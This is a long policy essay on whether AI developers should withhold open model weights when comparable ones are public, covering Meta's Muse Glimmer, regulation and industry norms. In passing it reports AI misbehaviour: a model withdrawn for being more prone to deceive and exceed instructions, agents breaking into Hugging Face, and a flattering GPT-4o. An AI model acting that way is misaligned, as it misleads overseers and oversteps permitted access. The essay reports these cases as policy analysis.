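Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in 16 months, on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with a good graphics card. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 on the firm's general index, just below the open models Kimi K2.5 (36) and Qwen3.6 27B (38).

Meta's safety framework did not require an assessment of Muse Glimmer 30B. According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model does not count as "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, Meta's leading model. Meta assessed it anyway as a precaution and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control. It inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control because the more capable Muse Spark had received the same ones.

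Meta did compare Muse Glimmer with other open models on six chemistry and biology benchmarks. Unsloth, a company that adapts models for home use, includes all six in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, its copy of the model card. Muse Glimmer scored below the larger Kimi K3 on every benchmark, and Meta concluded that releasing Muse Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Among models of its size, Muse Glimmer scored highest on two of the six.

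The comparison with Kimi K3 leaves out how easy the models are to run. On ProtocolQA, where models look for mistakes in laboratory procedures, Muse Glimmer scored 80.2% and Kimi K3 81.9%, but Meta had compressed Muse Glimmer to under 20 gigabytes, so it could run on much cheaper hardware. Other small models are a fairer baseline. Meta chose two, and Muse Glimmer beat the better one on this test, Gemma 4 31B, by 4.4 points. But it trailed Gemma on four of the other five benchmarks, including by 6.5 points on a virology test, so the overall conclusion is reasonable. The card does not mention hostile fine-tuning.

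Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave political reasons for opening the weights. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) quotes him describing Meta as "a strong supporter of open source". He complained that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and called for policy changes so that American open models could lead.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta would soon publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 57 on the same Artificial Analysis index. Meta's argument for Muse Glimmer does not apply to that model, because Meta could not exempt its flagship for being less capable than Muse Spark, and a comparison with small open models would no longer be relevant.

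### Two voice models that stayed private

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a speaker from a two-second recording. Meta published a research paper and audio samples but kept the model and its code private, citing the risk of misuse. It also described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech.

Voice cloning was already widely available when Meta withheld Voicebox. Anyone could download YourTTS, and ElevenLabs sold cloning as a hosted service. However, Meta had evidence that Voicebox was better than the open alternative. When cloning a voice from one language into another, Voicebox got 5.2% of words wrong on average, compared with 10.9% for YourTTS. Meta was therefore withholding a better model than the public one, though a fraudster imitating someone over a bad phone line might not have needed the improvement.

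In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that can clone a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI already used the model for ChatGPT's preset voices, so it was withholding only the ability to clone a voice of the user's choice. It offered that ability to a small group of partners, who had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. This decision concerned hosted access, so it is only indirect evidence about publishing weights.

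By then the alternatives were better. The company Coqui had published XTTS-v2, an open-weight model that could clone a voice from a six-second clip. Criminals were also already imitating voices without OpenAI's model. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it said it wanted to start a discussion about synthetic voices before deciding whether to release the tool more widely. It urged society to prepare, for instance by phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts. OpenAI did not argue that the existence of similar tools made Voice Engine harmless. A year later, it had not released the tool more widely.

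Other developers were split on whether to release similar models. Microsoft had withheld VALL-E in January 2023, but Coqui published the first version of XTTS three months after Meta announced Voicebox. In October 2024, academic researchers published the weights of F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model that uses flow matching, the technique Meta had described in its Voicebox paper. Meta's decision to publish the method but not the weights may have delayed a public equivalent, but it didn't prevent one.

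### The reasons developers give

None of the five announcements gives precedent as a reason to withhold. OpenAI cited precedent for GPT-2 in 2019, but for Voice Engine it cited misuse and preparation. Thinking Machines reasons similarly about models it might withhold in future. It says a model withheld today can become less risky as the world changes, which is an argument for waiting until defences improve. On that view, there is no reason to keep withholding a model once defenders are ready. A developer who withholds to set a precedent may want to continue even after the model has become harmless.

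Companies may care about precedent without mentioning it. A developer that cites precedent comes close to admitting that withholding the weights protects hardly anyone directly. It also risks being accused of a publicity stunt, as OpenAI was over GPT-2.

The public record is also skewed toward developers that publish weights, since they often explain why they think this is safe. A company that withholds the weights of a moderately capable model may never say that it considered publishing them. The absence of precedent from public explanations is therefore weak evidence about how companies decide in private.

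These cases also do not show what a developer would do if a model crossed the developer's own threshold and comparable weights were already public. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was below its High threshold, and Meta rated Muse Glimmer as moderate or lower risk, so either company could have defended its release without mentioning a competitor. Inkling comes closest, because Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison with existing open models, but the company had no published threshold for the model to cross.

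OpenAI hoped to influence other developers through gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wanted their method of hostile fine-tuning to guide future open releases, and Thinking Machines credits OpenAI's work on fine-tuning in its account of Inkling. OpenAI's example concerns how to test a model before publishing it, so a developer could follow it and still publish every model comparable to one already public.

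## Does restraint keep later regulation possible?

Some supporters of withholding are concerned less with the next developer than with governments that may want to limit open-weight models later. They argue that nobody can recall published weights, that businesses come to depend on them and then oppose limits, and that officials end up writing new rules that accommodate the models already public. Each step is plausible for open models as a group, but a developer deciding whether to release a single model needs to know what one more comparable release would change.

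### Shutting a model down

A government can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but it has no practical way to reach copies on private machines. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident. A company could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The bill covers a model offered to others only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it might not apply at all to a developer that gave its weights away.

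If a comparable model is already public, losing the power to shut down a second one makes little difference to misuse. But two models with the same hacking skills can have different faults. OpenAI could withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o because it hadn't published the weights. If someone finds a fault unique to a model whose weights are public, neither its developer nor a government can correct every copy. Publishing another comparable model therefore reduces regulators' control somewhat, but only over that model's own faults.

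### Dependence on open models

The best evidence on dependence comes from a report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) cites the report's findings that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

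The committees' chairmen compared this with the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. In 2012 a House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

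The Huawei case shows that dependence can make regulation slow and expensive, though Congress did eventually act. Dependence on AI models looks uneven so far. Airbnb says its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Cursor, a coding platform that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

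These companies mostly depend on having some cheap model they can adapt, and many models can meet that need. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, writes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers use them through an API. One more comparable release gives these companies another option and may make them less dependent on any particular developer. It may also attract a few new users.

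An American open release could make it easier to restrict Chinese models but harder to restrict all open models. Suppose 1,000 companies use Chinese open models, and switching to a closed American model would cost each of them $2 million. Banning the Chinese models would then cost them $2 billion. If a comparable American open model cut the cost of switching to $200,000 each, the ban would cost $200 million and fewer companies would fight it. But if the release also led another 500 companies to adopt open models, banning all open models of that capability would cost $3 billion instead of $2 billion.

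Whether withholding weights keeps regulation possible depends on which regulation a government might want. The House committees recommended a national programme to build American open-weight models, partly so that companies could stop relying on Chinese ones. A developer that withholds weights to keep a general limit on open models possible makes that narrower policy slightly harder to carry out.

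### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American ones. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* reports that officials had also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures.

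On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter against such limits, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Twenty-five companies signed at first, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes. Google and OpenAI signed later, and by August 273 companies and other organisations had signed.

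Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that did not sign. On 27 July Anthropic published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the people who carry those out are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for

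- tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China,
- action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's,
- and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei wants tests to settle whether open models pose an extra risk, but he does not say what should happen when a model fails a test that a public model would also fail. A regulator who agreed with his statement could block the new model because it is dangerous, or allow it because blocking it would protect hardly anyone.

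The administration dropped the harsher options for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. The Decoder, following the New York Times, attributes this to an outcry from Silicon Valley, which is what one would expect from the third step of the argument. Officials were still cautious in November, when they discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage their use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

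The outcry may not have been decisive, though. In the summer of 2025, a year before the letter, the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models, but the administration abandoned them because some officials thought too much regulation would slow American innovation. Industry officials also expected no tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026.

Dependence explains only part of the campaign. DoorDash signed the letter, but Airbnb is not among the listed signatories. The organisers would have had reason to lobby even if no customer had depended on an open model. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta also worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to adopt rules that locked in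 their lead.

One more comparable release probably would not have changed the dispute. Kimi K3 provoked it by approaching the frontier, and many weaker open models were already in use. Publishing may affect the developer more, since a company that builds a business around open weights gains a reason to defend them. Even this connection is weak. OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models private, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) grouped it with Anthropic two days before the letter appeared, but OpenAI still signed the letter.

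Critics of a ban also worried about precedent. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful one (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

### Laws that refer to public models

Dependence affects whether governments regulate. Public models can also affect what a rule requires, because legislators sometimes exempt models no more capable than those anyone can download. The European Union and the United States both wrote such exemptions in 2025.

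The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 6 covers protecting a model's weights against theft and unauthorised release, but it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing weights when better ones are free.

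The exemption from the security requirements in Commitment 6 depends only on the strongest public model, so a release that merely matches that model does not change which private models are exempt. Suppose regulators could score capability on a single scale, and the best public model scored 80. A private model at 78 would be exempt, whether or not another company published a second model at 80. A release at 84 would also exempt every private model between 80 and 84.

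Capabilities can't all be measured on one scale, so releasing a comparable model could still make a small difference. If the strongest public model owed its scores to memorised answers, as GLM-5.3 partly did in Irregular's tests, regulators might doubt that it justified an exemption. A second public model with a more reliable score would remove that doubt. The exemption also covers only security, so an exempt developer must still assess and reduce its model's serious risks under the rest of the Code.

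In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It limited exports of AI chips and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open one. A powerful enough open release would therefore have freed weaker closed models from the licence requirement without any new decision by the government.

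The exemptions were never tested. Soon after Trump took office, the White House announced that it would undo the Biden-era controls on advanced chips, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In November 2026, the department issued a new interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely. That rule restricts access to hardware, so it doesn't depend on which weights are public.

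The export rule ended because a new administration opposed it, so elections can matter more to regulation than any developer's restraint. Legislators can also regulate without using public models as a baseline, as Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models would allow.

### Can governments regulate new models anyway?

Critics of the argument say governments can regulate new models regardless of what is already public. American drone policy supports this view. By December 2025, police departments, farmers and construction companies were using drones from the Chinese company DJI, but the federal government still moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models.

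On 10 November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed similar rules for AI in the American AI Security Act (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

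*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. All these proposals followed the release of Kimi K3, so highly capable public weights did not stop legislators from proposing strict rules. Such weights may even have encouraged some of the proposals. The House committees' chairmen cited the hacking ability of Zhipu's newest open model as a reason to act quickly.

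Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models continue to trail closed ones by about four months, any closed model released in the first 14 months after enactment would probably have a public equivalent by the time those measures applied. Restraint during this period could preserve something for the law to control, but only if developers withheld models that would narrow the gap. Withholding a model that already has a public match wouldn't stop open models from catching up as quickly.

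A better argument for withholding matched models is that legislators often turn existing practice into law. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If every leading developer kept the weights of models above some capability threshold private, a law requiring this would change little for them. If they routinely published such weights whenever a rival had done so, legislators would have to ban a common practice or write an exception for matched models into the law. A single company can do only a little to establish the practice of withholding, which would also have to include the developers that publish the strongest open models.

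### Foreign developers

Most of those developers are Chinese, and American law cannot stop them from publishing weights abroad. A rule that bound only American companies would not affect the strongest public models, and neither would voluntary restraint by those companies. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on preventing AI-enabled biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.

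The United States can still influence foreign developers indirectly, for example by limiting their access to chips. China may also become less open for its own reasons. According to the House committees, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the most capable public models would increasingly be American. Today's Chinese models would remain available, but an American developer's decision whether to release the weights of its next generation would have more influence on what regulators could still control.

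### Does voluntary restraint weaken the case for law?

Withholding could also make regulation less likely, because legislators may see no need to require what companies already do. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing. A good record of voluntary restraint would make the voluntary approach easier to defend.

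A developer can reduce this danger by asking for a law at the same time. On 30 November Amodei published legislative proposals, including government power to block unsafe models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed voluntary initiatives such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but argued that one company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference shows legislators how far voluntary action can fall short of what a company thinks the law should require.

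OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, so at least two companies that keep their best weights private have not treated their own restraint as a substitute for law. Their support is less persuasive politically because both would benefit from rules that burden open competitors. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, has called scrutiny of open models potential regulatory capture, meaning that the largest companies could use safety rules to entrench themselves. A developer with no closed service to protect would be more convincing in supporting the same law.

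### Rules on release and rules on use

Much of the disagreement about whether regulation remains possible comes from not distinguishing rules on release, which govern what developers may publish, from rules on use, which govern what companies and public bodies may do with models they can already get.

| Proposal | What it would control | Effect when a comparable model is already public |
|---|---|---|
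| American AI Security Act | The release of powerful new models | Can block the new model, but not access to the shared capability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large systems that companies operate | Can stop hosted models, but not downloaded copies |
| China FIREWALL Act | Chinese open-weight models on government devices and in software that agencies buy | Still works if agencies can identify the models |
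| Disclosure plan discussed in November | Companies' use of Chinese models | Still works if companies know and report what they use |

Since July, American officials have made more progress with rules on use. In October the government made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models and to federal contract work, and to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of these measures depends on developers having withheld weights. Having many copies in circulation makes enforcement harder, but a government can still tell its own agencies what to install.

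These rules address dependence, espionage and hidden flaws, but they do little about deliberate misuse because criminals can ignore them. For example, a ban on DeepSeek in government offices would not have prevented the hacks of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

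Rules for hosting companies are a possible exception. A government could require the data centres that run the largest open models to monitor for misuse, even if the weights have been public for months. The liability rule that officials discussed for hosts of Chinese models would have put pressure on the same companies. But if it deterred the large, careful hosts, customers might turn to less careful ones. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicting that too much regulatory risk would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

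## Does a leading developer's choice change what others do?

Withholding a model when comparable ones are already public is worthwhile only if someone else responds to it, and other developers' responses matter most. Supporters of restraint fear that a respected company's release makes publishing weights look legitimate, and they hope that the same company's restraint would spread too. Developers copied one another in 2025 and 2026, but mostly under competitive or public pressure. Those that published the strongest open weights showed little sign of following anyone's restraint.

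### How a release makes publishing look normal

Before a company publishes weights, the employees who favour it usually have to persuade colleagues, lawyers and sometimes officials. This is easier if a company known for caution has already published something similar, because the employees can cite a case where a careful review ended in release. As more companies publish, withholding starts to look odd, and those who favour it have to justify it more.

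A new open model lowers the marginal risk of releasing the next one regardless of who published it, but how much it legitimizes open release depends on the publisher's reputation. If this claim about legitimacy is right, OpenAI's gpt-oss should have influenced other companies more than an equally capable model from an obscure laboratory would have. When a developer's model already has a public match, releasing it would do little to lower the marginal risk further, so most of its effect would come from any legitimacy it adds.

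The clearest evidence of influence would be a later developer citing the release by name as a reason for its own. Other signs would be a company rewriting its policy to allow similar releases, or publishing weights earlier than planned. Each of these could also happen without any influence. Companies cite whatever makes them look responsible, and two developers can change course at the same time in response to the same competitor.

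### After OpenAI returned to open weights

The citations that followed OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 give little support to the claim that a leading developer's choice changes what others do. Thinking Machines used OpenAI's testing method for Inkling but based its case for release on open models in general, and Meta compared Muse Glimmer with models from Google, Alibaba and Moonshot. Neither company justified publishing by pointing out that OpenAI had done it.

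OpenAI itself seems to have been responding to others. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models, came out about two weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss. A release can therefore change what a rival does, but the example here came from a Chinese newcomer, and competition explains its influence better than reputation does.

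Timing is no more helpful. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, which might look like imitation. But Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given around the end of 2025, describes a powerful new open model arriving every few weeks since that January. If such models appear at random, once every three weeks on average, the chance of at least one in any given fortnight is

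1 − e^(−2/3) ≈ 49%

Over four weeks it is 74%. Showing that gpt-oss had an effect would require evidence that releases became more frequent afterwards, or that a developer had planned to wait.

There is better evidence that withholding weights can make a developer look eccentric. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic the most notable omission from the industry's open letter of July 2026 and says nobody had admitted to leading the other side. Some supporters of open weights suspected AI safety groups of leading it, although most of those groups had stayed quietly neutral. Anthropic publicly denied wanting a ban but still kept its weights private, so the pressure affected the company's public explanations more than its actions.

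### The evaluator pledges of September 2026

The best recent example of developers copying restraint is about inspection by outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He called for slower progress and announced a first step that Anthropic would take alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

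Altman replied the same day, 12 September. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", according to his post as reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). Seventeen days later, six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). One company's promise had thus spread to its main rival and, in a much weaker form, to most of the American industry.

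Carrying out the pledge took longer. Anthropic announced its arrangement with the evaluation group METR on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge.

| | Anthropic's promise | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as the company's risk-assessment teams | Roughly that, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data and staff |
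| Publication | No editorial control by Anthropic | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Terms differ, and OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Task | Check safety practices, report incidents and assess alignment | Report on risks, incidents and practices | Answer specific questions about alignment, monitoring and evaluations |

Anthropic came fairly close to keeping its promise with METR, which has six employees inside the company. Its other partnerships are more limited. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because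 they feared losing trade secrets, but that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

OpenAI's version fell well short of the original idea. Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that none of the four was checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the original idea.

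Assessors have restricted contact with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Some critics see OpenAI's control over the process as the underlying problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

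OpenAI let outsiders examine unreleased models and parts of its training, though no law required it to. Anthropic's example probably contributed, since Altman was replying directly to Amodei, but it was not the only cause. Both companies were under heavy pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. By November, OpenAI was describing the assessments as support for its White House commitments, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, rather than as fulfilling Altman's pledge.

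### From evaluators to weights

The evaluator pledges are only indirect evidence about weights, because a rival gives up much less by matching them. A company that lets METR evaluate its models can still sell them to the same customers. It also benefits whether or not others follow, because an outside team may find faults that its own staff missed. A company that withholds weights when comparable models are already public loses users and directly protects hardly anyone, so the benefit of withholding depends much more on others doing the same.

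The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check whether a company "is actually following" the practices it claims to follow. But if a company's policy allows it to publish weights when a rival has done so, an evaluator could confirm that the company applied the policy correctly without preventing the release.

A company can also correct a partly kept promise about evaluator access. OpenAI could give its assessors access to Slack next year and make up for most of what they had been denied. If it promised to withhold weights and then released those of one model, it could not undo the release. Partly copying a leading developer's policy is therefore worth something for evaluator access and much less for withholding weights.

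Finally, both companies already kept the weights of their best models private. Decisions by companies that publish weights would matter most for open weights, and the pledges provide little evidence about those companies. Meta and NVIDIA, which publish weights, signed the White House document, but it committed them to an outside check on safety practices, not to any limit on release.

### Chinese open-weight developers

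The strongest evidence against the idea that restraint spreads comes from China. While OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their best models private throughout 2025 and 2026, Chinese developers published the weights of one strong model after another.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the clearest case. The nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. It refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Z.ai released the model without a public safety framework, according to The Next Web, and did not reply to TechCrunch's questions. It then released GLM-5.3.

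Z.ai was unusual more for its model's capability than for how little it disclosed about safety. Casper and his colleagues found little consistent or detailed reporting on safety work from the developers of recent popular open-weight models. Chinese rules do not fill this gap. Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

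American restraint may have had some effect despite this record, since nobody knows what Z.ai would have published if OpenAI and Anthropic had released everything. The record is also an imperfect test of whether developers follow each other's example. The American companies were protecting their sales as well as the public, so a Chinese developer had little reason to interpret their secrecy as a warning. But the whole industry could see that they withheld their most capable models for years. If that did not make open release at the frontier look irresponsible to Z.ai, one more company withholding a model when a comparable one is already public is unlikely to do so.

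Withholding weights may even encourage others to publish. Suppose three equally good open models share a market equally, and a fourth developer would publish only if it could win at least 30% of the users. With three competitors it would get 25%, so it stays out. If one of the three had withheld its weights, the fourth developer would get 33% and would publish. There would still be three public models, and the cautious developer's users would have gone to a developer that may have tested less carefully.

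The example assumes that users treat the models as interchangeable, which is roughly what a close public match implies. Under that assumption, the market effect of withholding works against its effect on norms. The norm would have to raise the newcomer's requirement from 30% to above 33% just to cancel out the market effect.

### Who can be influenced

Close competitors respond fastest because they watch one another's announcements, hire from the same pool of researchers and answer to the same officials and journalists. But they do not copy everything. In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, warned that Anthropic might take advantage of the delay and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had huge incentives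 to push past their own safety concerns. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

OpenAI's reasons concerned one model's behaviour, so a competitor with a better-behaved model could release it without rejecting OpenAI's example. Withholding weights when comparable models are already public has a similar weakness as a precedent. Unless the developer explains that it is applying a general rule, others can assume the decision was about that model or that company's business.

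A leading developer's decision to withhold weights is probably more valuable as a signal to American companies that publish weights than to closed laboratories, because the companies that publish could still change course. Thinking Machines has said it may hold back future models, and Meta planned to publish a much stronger model than Muse Glimmer. Both operate under the same public scrutiny as Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unknown whether another company's restraint would sway them, since neither has yet had to decide whether to release a dangerous model when a comparable one was already public.

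Developers abroad are harder to influence, partly because calls for restraint can come with demands that would disadvantage them. Amodei asked American companies to slow down but also called for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese developer could dismiss an American company's decision to withhold weights for the same reason, especially if that company sells hosted access.

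A model of a two-player race suggests that changing a rival's beliefs about catastrophe might work better. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that accounts for the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. That outcome ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would be more harmful, but not when its chip supply is restricted.

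The model concerns the pace of development, so it may not apply as well to the release of weights. A Chinese laboratory might suffer little of the harm if criminals used its AI model in another country. Still, the result suggests that a developer that withholds a model could do more good by sharing its evidence of danger than by setting an example. For instance, it could give Z.ai's researchers the results of its hostile fine-tuning tests, with the operational details removed.

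Governments have responded more to incidents than to examples set by developers. Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown within days, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", though he later unveiled the companies' voluntary commitments himself. Astral Codex Ten argues that the public hates to prepare for threats but readily overreacts after one strikes. On this view, campaigning against open weights now would use up political goodwill and fail, and the first serious attack with an open model would lead to restrictions anyway.

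The argument depends on a small disaster happening before a large one. The essay acknowledges that this might not happen with biological weapons, because attempts are rare and AI is improving quickly. The argument is also about lobbying, whereas a company can withhold its own weights without asking politicians for anything. Withholding them therefore need not use up much goodwill, but for the same reason, officials may not notice it.

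Researchers and employees are a smaller audience for a developer's choices, but they have some unusual powers. Connor Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019 after hearing an argument about norms. In 2026, OpenAI staff could cite Altman's public promise to give outside auditors employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers the company dismissed that autumn, says he had asked colleagues why the auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access despite the promise. Nobody had a good answer, but the auditors did not get the promised access either. A specific promise to withhold weights could give employees the same kind of leverage, and it would be harder to weaken because a company either publishes the weights or does not.

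### Two cases of restraint between states

Governments have tried unilateral restraint when their rivals already had the capability. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. The United States gave up fairly little, since it had nuclear weapons and its military doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that American work on biological weapons could show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. This argument about precedent did not depend on the Soviet Union disarming.

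The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Nixon's decision helped, but Britain had presented a draft before he announced it, so the treaty was not simply a response to American restraint. Nearly every country has since joined. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

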